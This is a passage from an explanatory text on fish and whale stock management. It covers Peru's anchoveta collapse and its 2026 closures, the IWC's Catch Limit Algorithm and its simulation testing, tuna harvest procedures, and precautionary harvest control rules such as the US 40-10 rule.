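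The first assessment, in 1965, found that the fleet was already taking about as much as the stock could sustain, around 8 million tonnes a year. The government responded with quotas and closed seasons. El Niño killed about three quarters of the fish-eating seabirds that year, which left more anchoveta for the boats. Later studies put the average sustainable catch at 10 million tonnes, and the government raised the quota in 1968. In *Stock Assessment of the Peruvian Anchovy (Engraulis ringens)* (1973), Boerema and Gulland put the sustainable catch at 8 to 10 million tonnes "under average conditions", and more when birds were scarce.

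Catches exceeded that range. Glantz's *Man, State, and Fisheries* gives an official peak of 12.4 million tonnes in 1970, while OECD's *Fisheries management in Peru* gives 13 million tonnes in 1971. The fleet killed more fish than either figure indicates, because pumps crushed many small anchoveta during unloading and factories under-reported others.

The quota limited the catch but not the number of boats and factories. It encouraged companies to build more, since those with the most capacity took the largest share before the season closed. By 1971 the industry needed only about half its capacity to catch and process the quota, so it could have handled roughly 20 million tonnes a year.

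### The collapse of 1972

Clark writes that at the end of 1971 the fishery looked like a biological success, if not an economic one. By March 1972, when boats were due to resume fishing after a two-month summer closure, Imarpe could see that hardly any young fish had arrived. It recommended keeping the fishery closed to protect the adults, but the government let the fleet fish until June.

A strong El Niño had meanwhile squeezed the remaining adults into a narrow band of cool water along the coast, where boats could find them easily. The fleet caught about 4.5 million tonnes in those few months. Glantz notes that the heavy fishing hid the poor state of the stock, much as the trawlers' catch rates later did for northern cod. By midyear little of the stock was left, and the fishery stayed effectively closed until March 1973. The 1973 catch was about 2 million tonnes.

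Surplus capacity made it harder to cut the catch. Owners had loans to repay on boats and plants that already stood idle half the time, and a closure would have left them with no income. This probably influenced the government in March 1972, when fishmeal was one of the country's two biggest exports. The fleet was also so large that a three-month delay was enough to do most of the damage.

In May 1973 the government nationalised the boats and factories. Glantz reports that heavily indebted owners welcomed this because it saved them from bankruptcy, while others thought they would have done better on their own. The state then subsidised fishermen through years of poor catches, until a financial crisis led it to sell the fleet in 1976. The OECD dates the stock's recovery to the late 1990s.

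### Why an average-year quota is unsafe

A quota can equal the true average yield and still destroy a stock. Suppose the invented stock from earlier, with a carrying capacity of 1,000,000 t, has a growth rate r of 0.6 in good years and 0.2 in bad ones. Its maximum sustainable yield is then 150,000 t in good conditions and 50,000 t in bad ones. The managers correctly estimate the average, 100,000 t, and set it as a fixed quota. The table compares this quota with a fixed harvest rate of 20%, the best rate for average conditions.

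| Stage | Stock under a quota of 100,000 t (t) | Stock under a harvest rate of 20% (t) |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| After 10 good years | 777,000 | 665,000 |
| After 5 bad years | 496,000 | 381,000 |
| After 10 bad years | 229,000 | 271,000 |
| After 11 bad years | 165,000 | 256,000 |
| 5 years after good conditions return | gone | 557,000 |

Over the first decade, the fleet takes 500,000 t less than good conditions would have allowed, but the stock grows by only 277,000 t because crowding slows its growth. The bad years then remove more than the good years added. If good conditions return after ten bad years, the stock adds 106,000 t in the next year, which is just enough to sustain the quota. If they return after eleven, it adds only 83,000 t and keeps shrinking despite the good conditions.

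The harvest rate does better, with the catch falling from 133,000 t in the first bad year to 54,000 t in the eleventh. But the best rate in bad conditions is 10%, and the 20% rate would eventually reduce the stock to nothing if those conditions lasted. To avoid this, managers need to notice that productivity has changed and lower the rate.

Because anchoveta are short-lived, all this can happen in months. After the collapse, Clark advised scientists to stop combining observations from different periods into one set of population figures, because the averages might be "useless or even dangerous". He wanted them to relate the stock's growth to ocean conditions from the start, and to check catch data against independent surveys.

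### Overfishing or climate

According to one account of 1972, the assessments were sound and the recruitment failure was a freak event, which the government made much worse by letting the fleet catch the surviving adults. The timing of Imarpe's warning and the size of the catch that followed support this account. The long delay in recovery does too, since the fleet kept taking millions of tonnes from a small stock.

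The other account is that the ocean had changed what the stock could produce, so the assessments no longer described the stock. Clark himself suspected that the warm water killed most of the fish born the year before. He inferred this from the ages of the fish in the catch, but those also depend on where boats fish, and nobody saw masses of dead anchoveta. He even suggested that too little fishing in 1971 may have contributed, by leaving more adults than the plankton could feed once El Niño arrived. That idea relies on his estimate that almost no anchoveta died of natural causes between 1965 and 1972, which is hard to believe because birds, bonito and sea lions all eat them.

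El Niño can't be the whole explanation, because recruitment had failed before the warm water came. A shortage of adults is not an obvious cause either. Clark thought the spawning stock had probably grown between 1965 and 1971, although surveys of floating eggs showed a steep decline over the same years. He considered the egg surveys too crude to settle the matter.

The evidence for what fishing did after March 1972 is much stronger than for why the young fish failed to appear. Overfishing probably turned a bad year into a collapse. But even a perfectly enforced quota of 10 million tonnes would have been far too high in 1972, because the fleet ran the stock down by catching less than half of that.

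### The present system

Peru now sets a new quota for each season from a recent survey, and can stop the fishing at any point. The OECD describes the rules for the north-central stock, which supplies about 90% of landings. Imarpe's ships cross the fishing grounds with echo sounders, which estimate the weight of fish from the sound the schools reflect. Its scientists project the stock forward under favourable, neutral and unfavourable ocean conditions, usually for less than six months. The Ministry of Production then sets the quota, considering both the scientific advice and the industry's needs. Under two formal limits, the stock must stay above 5 million tonnes and the exploitation rate, a measure of how heavily the fleet fishes, should stay below 0.35.

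Before a season opens fully, boats fish for two weeks on a trial basis to check the survey. In the June 2023 trial, they caught so many juveniles (anchoveta shorter than 12 cm) that the ministry cancelled the season.

Since 2009 each vessel has had its own share of the quota, so an owner no longer gains by racing the others. Companies responded by using fewer, larger boats. The number of active steel-hulled vessels in the north-central fishery fell by 128, or 40%, between 2009 and 2013. Owners cannot carry uncaught quota over to the next season, so they lose it if the season closes early.

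During the season, the ministry, known as PRODUCE, closes areas where boats are catching too many juveniles. For ten days in May 2025, for example, it banned anchoveta fishing within 40 nautical miles of the coast in the north and within 10 nautical miles further south (PRODUCE, 2025). Imarpe can recommend such a closure within days because it receives reports from observers, landing sites and electronic logbooks on the boats. The OECD points out that monitoring on this scale is expensive and pays only because the fishery is so large. Peru manages its smaller southern stock in a more traditional way.

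### The 2026 season

The ministry opened the first season of 2026 in early April with a quota of 1,914,049 t, 36% below the year before, according to WeAreAquaculture's *Peru's anchovy quota has been announced* (2026). The ministry expected the season to bring in about $855 million from exports and provide more than 47,000 jobs. Juveniles could make up no more than 10% of the catch on any trip.

Boats far exceeded that limit from early on. A ten-day closure in late April reduced the juvenile catch for only a few days. IMARPE's *Persistencia de zonas de incidencia de juveniles y eventos de enmallamiento* (2026) reported that juveniles made up more than 60% of the catch by weight on 8 May, the day after boats resumed fishing. The institute concluded that the closure had not been enough and asked for at least 15 more days of closure within 30 nautical miles of most of the north-central coast.

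A general suspension followed from 27 May to 10 June (WeAreAquaculture, *Warm sea conditions force a new temporary suspension of anchovy fishing*, 2026). The ministry then suspended the season again without letting the boats back out. Gestión's *Produce suspende la pesca de anchoveta en la zona Norte-Centro* (2026) reported the announcement on 11 June, while an IMARPE bulletin (2026) dates the suspension from 10 June. The same bulletin reports that the sea surface off the northern port of Paita was 7 °C warmer than normal in the third week of June.

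Imarpe surveyed the stock again in mid-August with 22 industrial vessels. WeAreAquaculture's *Peru ends first 2026 anchovy fishing season amid persistently warm waters* (2026) reports that the fish were growing and had begun to spawn, but were low in fat, and that 65% were juveniles. The ministry ended the season on 21 August. The fleet had caught 471,000 t, about a quarter of the quota, and juveniles made up 51.6% of the catch, according to SeafoodSource's *Peru ends North-Central anchovy season after lengthy pause* (2026). The closures therefore limited the total catch much better than they protected young fish.

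In October the ministry ruled out a second season. Peláez (2026), in *Produce descarta segunda temporada de anchoveta*, reports that Imarpe put the stock at 5.12 million tonnes on 7 October, down 28% since the summer survey at the start of the year and 23% below the usual level for winter and spring. Juveniles made up 79% of the fish by number and 65% by weight, which leaves about 1.8 million tonnes of adults. The stock was only 120,000 tonnes above the 5 million tonne floor, so even a small quota could have taken it below.

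### What the halt cost and what it achieved

If exports fell in line with the catch, the first season earned about $640 million less than the ministry had forecast. This estimate is rough, because fishmeal prices may rise when Peru produces less, and it excludes the second season. SeafoodSource puts the exports lost to the closure of the first season of 2023 at more than $1.4 billion. García Olano (2026), in *Pesca de anchoveta*, reports that Peru's index of fishing output fell by almost 75% in May and by 31% over the first five months of the year. Iparraguirre (2026), in *Produce cierra el 2026 sin segunda temporada de anchoveta*, reports that the industry's association has asked the government for tax measures, financing and health cover for crews, and warns that the fleet may stand idle until 2027. The ministry authorised exploratory fishing in October, but for white anchovy, a different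 species (El Comercio's *Ministerio de la Producción autoriza a Imarpe ejecución de pesca exploratoria* (2026)).

The surveyed fall of 28%, to 5.12 million tonnes, implies a summer stock of about 7.1 million tonnes. Catching the full quota would have left about 5.2 million tonnes, just above the floor, if nothing else had changed. But the stock fell by 2 million tonnes while the fleet landed less than half a million. Without the halt, if boats had caught the remaining 1.44 million tonnes of the quota, the October figure might have been as low as 3.7 million tonnes. This is the worst case, because some of those fish would have died anyway, but the quota that looked safe in April was clearly too high by October.

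It is less certain how much of the fall was real. Imarpe found that the warm water had driven the fish closer to the coast, further south and deeper, and echo sounders can miss fish that have moved to unusual places. Clark warned of this source of error in the 1970s. With the stock so close to the floor, a 3% survey error would be enough to put it on the other side.

The share of juveniles may also be high because many young fish have arrived, in which case the stock could grow quickly in 2027 if they survive the warm water. But if it is high mainly because adults have died or moved away, there may be too few spawners to replace the next losses. Imarpe can tell which explanation is right only by surveying the stock again to see how many juveniles have grown into adults. Even a good result would not prove that the closure caused the recovery, because the ocean may have cooled by then.

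## Whaling: a quota rule tested on simulated populations

The quotas for cod and anchoveta each depended on an estimate that was wrong. In the 1980s, scientists advising the International Whaling Commission, the body of governments that regulates whaling, began work on a quota rule that would protect whales even when its estimates were wrong. They tested rival rules on simulated whale populations before choosing one. Two earlier systems had failed, and the new rule avoids the main fault of each.

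### The Blue Whale Unit

From 1932 until 1972, most limits on Antarctic whaling covered several species at once and were set in Blue Whale Units. One blue whale counted as one unit, as did two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales. Holt's *Sharing the Catches of Whales in the Southern Hemisphere* traces the unit to agreements between Norwegian and British whaling companies. The companies wanted to keep up the price of whale oil by producing less, so they compared whales by the oil each one yielded, about 110 barrels for a blue whale.

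Governments later adopted the unit and set a limit of 16,000 a year with little science behind it. The scientists who came up with the figure did not know how many whales there were. At a 1944 conference, Norway proposed 16,000, the United States 15,000 and Britain 20,000, and all three thought having some limit mattered more than the figure. The Commission, which first met in 1949, kept the limit at 16,000 until 1953.

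A limit in units leaves whalers free to choose the species. A catch of 10,000 blue whales and 12,000 fin whales comes to 16,000 units, and so does a catch of 1,000 blue whales and 30,000 fin whales. The season closed when the fleets together reached the total, so each crew wanted as much oil as possible before then. One blue whale gave as much oil as two fin whales and took only one chase. Gunners also earned larger bonuses for larger species. Because fin whales covered the cost of the voyages, crews could go on shooting any blue whale they met, even after blue whales became too scarce to make a voyage profitable by themselves.

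None of this showed in the total catch. In the first three seasons under the Commission, the fleets caught 16,059, 16,413 and 16,006 units, almost exactly the limit. In 1954 the Commission's scientists concluded that blue whales were still declining and that fin whales were now declining too. Blue whales had supplied more than 80% of Antarctic production in 1930/31. Holt's figures for the factory fleets, converted into units, show how little of the catch blue whales made up in the 1960s and 1970s.

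| Species | Whales caught, 1961/62 to 1978/79 | Blue Whale Units |
|---|---|---|
| Blue | 2,200 | 2,200 |
| Fin | 89,500 | 44,750 |
| Humpback | 600 | 240 |
| Sei and Bryde's | 118,300 | 19,700 |

Blue whales account for about 3% of these units. The drop is partly due to a ban on catching them, but the Commission usually protected a species only when it was close to extermination.

Scientists had been suggesting separate limits for each species since the early 1950s. In 1956 they proposed 1,500 blue whales, 1,250 humpbacks and 26,000 fin whales, which adds up to 15,000 units. The Commission replied that separate limits were impractical and relied on a later opening date for blue whales instead. In 1954 the scientists had thought that a total of 11,000 to 12,000 units might be sustainable, but they recommended 14,500 because they expected governments to refuse a larger cut. The Commission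 stopped using the unit starting with the 1972/73 season, and the fleets moved on to the minke whale, the smallest of the group, which they had largely ignored while bigger whales were plentiful.

### Stock categories and the moratorium

In 1974 the Commission adopted the New Management Procedure, which required scientists to sort whale stocks into three categories by relative abundance (Goodman 2017, *Evolution of the IWC Scientific Committee*). The benchmark was the stock size that gives the maximum sustainable yield, which scientists put at 60% of the unfished number. Whaling had to stop on any stock more than a tenth below that benchmark, or below 54% of its unfished size.

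To apply this rule, scientists needed to know how many whales a stock had now, how many it had before whaling began, and how fast it could grow. They rarely had reliable figures for any of these. Suppose that a stock has 50,000 whales today. If it once had 90,000, it stands at 56% and whaling may continue, but if it once had 95,000, it stands at 53% and whaling must stop. Nobody could estimate the number of whales alive several decades earlier precisely enough to choose between those figures, so each side could defend the answer it preferred. In 1992 the Commission acknowledged that its classification rules had "proved to be deficient in several respects" (International Whaling Commission, 1998).

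By then the Commission had stopped setting catches. In 1982 it voted for a pause in commercial whaling, usually called the moratorium. *The Revised Management Procedure Of The International Whaling Commission* (Hammond and Donovan, 2003) reports that one reason given was that scientists could not calculate safe limits with the methods they had. Goodman, who works for Japan's whaling research institute, objects that the Commission's scientists never advised that a complete ban was necessary.

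The Commission then asked its scientists for a better method, and they spent eight years on it. They tested several candidate procedures on simulated populations and in 1991 chose one by a scientist named Cooke, according to the Norwegian Computing Center's *Documentation of CLA*. The Commission adopted Cooke's procedure in 1994 as the core of its Revised Management Procedure.

### How the Catch Limit Algorithm works

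The chosen rule is the Catch Limit Algorithm. *Simulation trials for a re-tuned Catch Limit Algorithm* (Aldrin, Huseby and Schweder, 2006) sets out the whole calculation. The algorithm needs only the number of whales caught each year since whaling began and the survey counts with their margins of error. It does not use catch rates, which had misled the assessors of northern cod.

The population model is nearly as simple as the logistic equation. If P is the number of whales now, P₀ the number before whaling and μ (mu) a measure of how productive the stock is, then

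next year's stock = P − catch + 1.4184 × μ × P × (1 − (P/P₀)²)

Squaring the crowding term makes the population grow fastest at about 58% of its unfished size instead of 50%. The model leaves out the whales' ages and sexes and the years a calf takes to mature.

Three quantities are unknown. Productivity μ can be anywhere from 0 to 0.05. The present stock can be any share D of the unfished stock, from 0 to 1. The surveys may be biased, and the algorithm allows for counts that are too low by any amount or too high by up to two thirds. It starts by treating every combination of the three as equally likely. For each pair of μ and D, it calculates how large the unfished stock must have been for the recorded catches to reduce it to the share D. This gives a complete history of the stock, and the algorithm then gives more weight to combinations that match the survey counts well.

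The algorithm deliberately gives surveys much less weight than a statistician normally would. It multiplies their variances by 16, which makes each margin of error four times as wide, so sixteen surveys together carry the weight that one usually would. A single freak count, like the one that misled Canada's cod assessors in 1986, moves the quota only a little, but the quota also responds slowly to real changes.

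Every combination implies its own quota:

quota = 3 × μ × (D − 0.54) × P

If D is 0.54 or less, the quota is zero. The 1974 procedure used the same 54% threshold, but here the quota rises gradually from zero, so a small error near the threshold changes the quota only slightly. The table shows the quota for a stock of 50,000 whales with μ at 0.02, next to the number of whales that the model adds in a year.

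| Share of unfished size (D) | Quota | Natural growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.54 | 0 | 1,005 |
| 0.60 | 180 | 908 |
| 0.70 | 480 | 723 |
| 0.75 | 630 | 621 |
| 0.90 | 1,080 | 270 |

The quota equals the stock's growth when the stock is at about 75% of its unfished size. Both are proportional to μ, so this balance point is the same however productive the stock is. If the managers knew everything exactly, the stock would settle there, well above the size that gives the largest yield.

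Because the available information is inexact, the algorithm produces a distribution of possible quotas, and someone has to decide which point in it to use. The most cautious of the standard versions uses the 40th percentile, the value that 40% of the distribution falls below. Suppose good surveys narrow the possible quotas to an even spread between 400 and 600 whales. The 40th percentile is then 480. If poor surveys leave an even spread from 0 to 1,000, the middle of the distribution is still 500, but the 40th percentile drops to 400. Poorer information leads to a smaller quota, so whalers who want a larger one have a reason to pay for better surveys.

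This works only below the midpoint. At the 52nd percentile, the quota in the same example would be 504 with good surveys and 520 with poor ones, which would reward poor surveys. Aldrin and colleagues call values above the midpoint "conceptually problematic" for this reason. Yet when they wrote, Norway's version for minke whales used the 52nd percentile.

Butterworth (2008), in *Some Lessons from Implementing Management Procedures*, explains that the whaling procedure also includes a phase-out in case surveys stop. Once a set period has passed without a new survey, the quota shrinks further the longer the gap lasts, so a government cannot keep an old quota by declining to count the whales.

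### Testing the rule before using it

The whaling scientists' method for choosing between rules is now called management strategy evaluation. Punt, Butterworth and colleagues describe it in *Management strategy evaluation* as a comparison of complete strategies, which include how scientists collect and analyse data and how the results become a quota. Managers first turn their aims into measurable outcomes, such as the average catch, how much it varies and how small the stock becomes. Scientists then list the things that might be wrong and build a simulated population, called an operating model, for each. A test normally needs many operating models.

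In each run, the computer tracks the true number of whales but gives the quota rule only the kind of data that managers would have. Each simulated year, it produces a survey count with random error, applies the rule, removes the catch and lets the population breed. The rule's errors therefore affect the population, and the effects appear in later surveys. Punt and colleagues stress that this feedback distinguishes the method from a simple projection with a constant quota. Such a projection overstates the risk because managers would normally react to new data.

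The simulated whales are much more complicated than those in the algorithm's own equation. They have ages and sexes, and their fertility depends on how many adults there are. So even in the easiest trial, the algorithm relies on a model that is wrong. Most of the harder trials add a particular error or misfortune:

| What goes wrong | How Aldrin and colleagues simulated it |
|---|---|
| Biased surveys | Counts 50% too high, or 50% too low |
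| False catch records | Past catches twice the reported number |
| Changing environment | Carrying capacity halves or doubles over 100 years |
| Disasters | An event that halves the population, once every 50 years on average |
| Severe depletion | Whaling starts with the stock at 5% of its unfished size |
| Infrequent surveys | One every ten years instead of every five |

They ran each of 33 trials 100 or 400 times with different random errors. The starting stock was usually 99%, 60% or 30% of its unfished size, and the maximum sustainable yield was usually 1% or 4% of the stock a year. The 1% figure is pessimistic, since a stock that grows so slowly takes generations to recover from an excessive catch.

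The original developers simulated 100 years in their trials, partly because computers in the late 1980s were slow. They tuned the algorithm by adjusting it until a nearly unfished, slow-growing stock reached a chosen median size after a century. Aldrin and colleagues extended this trial to 300 years and found that a century was too short. A version tuned to leave 60% of the unfished stock after 100 years left 73% after 300, while the versions tuned to 66% and 72% left 74% and 76%. The stock reached its lowest point shortly before year 100 and then grew for about two centuries. As surveys accumulate, the range of possible quotas narrows and the choice of percentile matters less. The stock then approaches the balance point of the quota formula, about 75%.

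The versions differed more in the harder trials. Aldrin and colleagues compared the three standard versions with two that replaced the 3 in the quota formula with 4.7 or 9.3. The version with 9.3 gave larger catches but had a considerable risk of leaving the stock too small in six trials. These included all three trials in which surveys counted 50% too many whales and one in which half the historical catch was missing from the records. The version with 4.7 performed much like the one Norway used.

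In later 300-year runs, the 4.7 version never drove a stock to extinction. When surveys overestimated the stock by no more than 50% and records covered at least half of the past catch, the worst result was for a stock that began at 30% of its unfished size. After 100 years, it was at 24% or less in one run out of twenty. In the trials with random disasters, stocks came close to extinction in a few runs under every version of the rule.

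A growing carrying capacity also caused problems. If the ocean comes to support twice as many whales, a stock at 70% of its old unfished size is at only 35% of its new one. The algorithm still uses the old size for comparison, so it permits whaling on a population that is small relative to what the ocean can now support. Whether that counts as a failure depends on the choice of baseline, and Aldrin and colleagues leave the question open.

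### Two populations counted as one

Whales from different breeding populations often feed in the same waters, where surveyors cannot tell them apart. Martien, Gregovich and Punt tested what happens when managers mistake two populations for one in *Defining the appropriate ‘Unit-To-Conserve’ under the International Whaling Commission’s Revised Management Procedure*. One population lived near the coast and the other further out, and together they could reach 7,500 whales. Earlier whaling had reduced the coastal population to 30% of its unfished size and left the other almost untouched. The algorithm set one quota from the combined count, and whalers took all of it near the coast as long as enough whales remained there. The test was whether the coastal population exceeded 54% of its unfished size after 100 years.

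When the two populations had the same carrying capacity and a maximum yield of 4% a year, the coastal population always recovered. With a maximum yield of 1%, it recovered in fewer than 10% of runs, except when 0.5% of the whales moved between the populations each year, in which case it recovered in 69% of runs.

Precise surveys made the outcome worse. With a typical survey error of 30%, the productive coastal population usually recovered unless it made up only a tenth of the total. With an error of 4%, it recovered in 73% of runs when it was half the total and less often when it was smaller. The algorithm raises the quota when the counts are precise, so if the surveys count the wrong unit, whalers can take more whales from the population least able to withstand it. This is an extreme case, because most whale surveys can't achieve an error of 4% and the Commission's guidelines assume at least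 15%. But it shows that the algorithm's safety margin covers uncertainty about the count, not about what the surveyors are counting.

Better genetics may not solve the problem. Martien and colleagues point out that most existing methods cannot distinguish two populations that exchange 0.5% of their members a year, even though in many of their trials such populations needed separate quotas.

The Revised Management Procedure deals with this by dividing the ocean into what Hammond and Donovan call Small Areas, each with its own limit. An area should contain a single stock, or stocks so well mixed that whalers can only catch them in proportion to their numbers. When scientists are less sure how the populations are divided, they draw more and smaller areas. Whalers then cannot take a whole region's quota from the bay nearest their port. This protection works only if the scientists suspected that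 there was more than one population.

### A rule the Commission has never used

The International Whaling Commission has never used its own procedure to set a commercial catch limit. The Commission's *The 'moratorium'* explains that governments first want an inspection and observation scheme to ensure that whalers keep to the limits. Its *Resolution 1994-5* (1994) also calls for international collaboration on surveys and for arrangements to keep total catches within the limits over time. Goodman blames politics, writing that the split between governments for and against whaling has made the organisation dysfunctional.

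The simulation trials include false records of past catches, but they assume that whalers take exactly the quota from then on. They therefore don't test how the rule would perform if whalers exceeded the quota, which is a good technical reason to insist on inspection. Holt describes how the Commission operated for decades without international inspectors, and how evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its catch figures on a large scale.

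Some countries use the algorithm on their own. Norway, which objected to the moratorium and is not bound by it, applies the algorithm to minke whales in the northeastern Atlantic. Japan left the Commission in 2019 and now hunts only in its own waters. The Fisheries Agency of Japan reports that it calculated that year's limits for sei and Bryde's whales with the Norwegian program and a tuning level of 0.6, the least cautious of the three standard versions. No country has used the rule for nearly as long as the 100 or 300 years the trials cover, so the evidence for its long-term safety still comes almost entirely from simulations.

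South Africa provides a better test of how such rules work in practice. It has used simulation-tested rules for its main fisheries since around 1990, starting with anchovy. Butterworth, who helped develop them, reports that from the late 1990s officials changed a recommended quota only when new scientific information justified it. By contrast, the Canadian government decided in 1989 to exceed its own target rate for cod. Butterworth credits South Africa's success partly to negotiation, since the fishing companies agree to the formula before they know what quotas it will produce.

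The South African rules include a clause for exceptional circumstances, which lets managers override the formula if the stock moves outside the range covered by the simulations. Butterworth says that this has happened more often than the simulations predicted. Scientists usually base the range on how a stock has behaved in the past, but changes in the ocean can push the stock outside it. Scientists could simulate a wider range of possibilities, but a rule that passed every test would then allow smaller catches, and the industry would ask why they added those particular adverse scenarios. Butterworth would rather accept more frequent overrides than lose the industry's agreement. He also accepts that no rule can cope with every conceivable hypothesis, so someone must judge which ones are plausible enough to test.

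Such a judgement can go out of date. Punt and colleagues report that American managers used a simulation-tested rule for Pacific sardine from 1998 to 2012, but had to revise it because new data changed the estimated relationship between ocean conditions and the number of young fish.

### Tuna fisheries

Among international fisheries, tuna fisheries have adopted the method most widely. The commission for southern bluefin tuna was the first tuna body to adopt a tested rule, and the Indian Ocean commission has three, according to García, Altuna-Etxabe and colleagues (2025), in *Report of the Project “External Review of the Overall ICCAT MSE Process”*. Their review covers the International Commission for the Conservation of Atlantic Tunas, which adopted a harvest control rule for North Atlantic albacore in 2017 and added a full procedure, including the data to collect, in 2021. The commission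 then adopted procedures for Atlantic bluefin in 2022 and North Atlantic swordfish in November 2024.

Atlantic bluefin raised the same difficulty as the whales. Managers had always treated the eastern and western stocks separately, although the fish mix at sea. Scientists built operating models with both stocks, several areas and different degrees of mixing, and about seven groups tested candidate rules on them. This took so long that the data in the models became outdated, and updating them caused further delay. Work on western skipjack went much faster, largely because one country takes more than 95% of the catch and few people had to agree. The Atlantic commission has made the least progress where one rule must cover several tropical species. García and colleagues expected a decision on that rule in 2026 at the earliest.

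### Rules trained by machine learning

In all these cases, scientists wrote a handful of candidate rules and used simulation to choose among them. A computer can also search for a rule. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues did this with deep reinforcement learning. A neural network controlled the simulated fishing, and a training program adjusted the network to improve its score, which rose with the long-term catch and fell if a stock dropped below a danger threshold.

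The trained rule was compared with the best constant harvest rate and the best constant escapement rule on four simulated fisheries. With one species, training reproduced constant escapement. With three species but only one of them fished, all the rules did about equally well. When the fleet caught two of the three species, the trained rule did best, and it kept its lead when the growth rate of one species drifted over time, as it might in a changing climate. In that last case, many of the simulated stocks crashed under the constant harvest rate with the best overall score. Like constant escapement, the trained rule stopped fishing below a certain stock size, but that size depended on how many of the other species there were.

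These simulations assume that the manager knows the exact size of every population and that the fleet does exactly what the manager decides. The whaling trials were designed to test rules against errors in population estimates, which caused most of the damage in the cod fishery. Montealegre-Mora and colleagues randomly varied the parameters of their models and found that the trained rule still beat constant escapement, but they did not add survey errors. A fair comparison with the Catch Limit Algorithm would have to include biased counts and false catch records.

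A trained rule is also hard to inspect. Training does not guarantee that the rule is close to the best possible, so users can judge it only by comparing it with others. Once fishermen and officials have the estimates, they can work through the whaling formula with a pocket calculator, but they cannot do that with a neural network. This may affect adoption. Butterworth already prefers rules that follow directly from survey data to those that require a population model, because people in the industry find the survey-based rules easier to understand.

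## The precautionary reforms: stock limits and safety margins

The whaling scientists built caution into their quota rule, and in the 1990s governments accepted the same principle for fisheries in general, agreeing that fleets should catch less when managers know less about a stock. Many countries have since set a stock size at which fishing must fall sharply or stop, and they keep quotas below the scientists' best estimate of the sustainable catch as a safety margin.

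Scientists had reported uncertainty long before this, but doing so tended to raise quotas. Mace and Sissenwine, in *Coping with Uncertainty*, recall that managers and politicians given a range of estimates often chose a quota from the risky end. If scientists advised that a stock could sustain between 80,000 and 120,000 t a year, a minister under pressure from the fleet could pick 120,000 t and truthfully say that it lay within the advice. A wider range made an even higher quota defensible. Reporting a range could therefore harm a stock more than giving a single figure.

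### The 1995 agreement

The UN Fish Stocks Agreement of 1995 reversed this in law. It covers stocks that straddle national waters and the high seas, and species such as tuna that migrate long distances. The agreement requires countries to be more cautious when information is uncertain, unreliable or inadequate, and they may not use a lack of information as a reason to delay protective measures (United Nations, 1995). When scientists know too little about a stock to work out a limit, managers can use a provisional one from a similar, better-known stock, but they must monitor the fishery more closely until they can revise it. If a natural event badly harms a stock, countries must act at once to keep fishing from making the damage worse, which Peru's government failed to do in March 1972.

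Under the agreement, managers should also set two reference points for each stock. The target is what they aim for, and they may miss it in either direction as long as they don't overshoot it on average. The limit marks the edge of safe fishing, and the risk of crossing it must be "very low". Managers must decide in advance what to do if a stock approaches the limit.

The agreement also changed the role of maximum sustainable yield. It treats the fishing rate that produces this yield as the minimum standard for a limit, so a country may choose a stricter limit but not a looser one. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which reported on the talks, called the guidelines a significant step forward for this reason.

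The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) wrote more detailed guidance on the precautionary approach. The National Academies' *Excerpts from the Food and Agriculture Organization Report Precautionary Approach to Fisheries* include a list of possibilities for scientists to consider before they recommend a quota. Catch rates may not follow the size of the stock, boats may under-report their catch, and the environment may change for years at a time. The cod and anchoveta assessments had gone wrong in much the same ways. Under the guidance, managers should also be cautious when their monitoring is too weak to detect a decline, even if nobody has seen one.

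Another FAO paper describes the aim as keeping the probability of bad events "within acceptable limits". It leaves governments to decide what is acceptable, and they have chosen very different figures. Mace and Sissenwine thought the change in attitude was stronger on paper than in practice.

### Cutting the harvest rate as a stock shrinks

A harvest control rule is a formula, fixed in advance, that turns the latest data into a quota. Since the reforms, the usual rule allows the full harvest rate while the stock is above a set size, lowers the rate as the stock shrinks below that size, and allows no fishing below a second, much smaller size.

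On the US West Coast, the cut begins when a stock drops below 40% of its unfished size, and the quota reaches zero at 10%. Managers call this the 40-10 rule. If D is the stock as a percentage of its unfished size, then between those two points

share of the full harvest rate = (40 / D) × (D − 10) / 30

The table applies the rule to an invented stock with an unfished size of 1,000,000 t and a full harvest rate of 10%.

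| Stock, % of unfished size | Share of the full rate | Quota (t) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 50,000 |
| 40 | 100% | 40,000 |
| 30 | 89% | 26,700 |
| 20 | 67% | 13,300 |
| 15 | 44% | 6,700 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

Below 40% of the stock's unfished size, the quota falls in a straight line, but the harvest rate drops slowly at first and then steeply, so the strongest protection comes only when the stock is far below 40%. The Pacific Fishery Management Council's *Harvest Specifications Impact Analysis for 2027-28 Biennium* (2026) gives the example of canary rockfish, a long-lived bottom fish that scientists expect to be at 34% of its unfished size in 2027. At that size, the formula gives 94% of the full harvest rate, which cuts the catch from 643 t to about 605 t. The council's own figure is 606 t. If a stock falls below 25%, the council classes it as overfished and must follow a separate plan to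 rebuild it.

Europe's version comes from the International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES), whose scientists advise governments on quotas. They first estimate a limit, the size of spawning stock below which too few young fish may appear. They then set a higher level, chosen so that a stock estimated to be at that level has only a 5% chance of actually being below the limit. If the estimate has a typical error of 20%, the higher level is about 1.4 times the limit. For many stocks, ICES also uses this level as the trigger for cuts. Above it, ICES advises fishing at the rate that gives the maximum sustainable yield, and below it, the advised rate falls in proportion to the stock. If the stock couldn't get back above the limit in the short term even without fishing, ICES normally advises a catch of zero.

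Both rules depend on the estimated size of the stock, not its real size. If an assessment puts a stock at twice its true size, the cut under the American rule starts only when the real stock has fallen to 20% of its unfished size. Such a rule would have done little to protect northern cod in 1986, when scientists thought the stock had recovered.

The limit is also an estimate, and sometimes a poor one. Regular (2025), in *Extending the Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Assessment Model*, compared two ways of setting it for northern cod, using models that made different assumptions about natural deaths. The limit varied by 48,000 t between models when it was defined as the spawning stock that produces half the greatest possible number of young fish. It varied by about 260,000 t when it was defined as 40% of the stock size that gives the maximum sustainable yield.

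Another problem with the second method is that someone has to choose which years count as normal, because cod now mature and die at different rates than they did in the 1950s. That choice alone changed the stock size for maximum yield by about 1 million tonnes. It would move the limit by 400,000 tonnes, as much as the whole spawning stock weighed in 2021. Regular recommended the first method, a more formal version of the limit that Canada had used since 2010.

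### The American safety margin

The 40-10 rule applies to a quota that already includes a safety margin. Congress changed the main US fisheries law in 2006 to require annual catch limits, and officials then had to allow for scientific error when they set them. Scientists on the West Coast start with the overfishing limit, the catch they would get by applying the rate for maximum sustainable yield to the estimated stock. They reduce it according to how uncertain it is and how much risk managers accept:

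quota = overfishing limit × exp(zσ)

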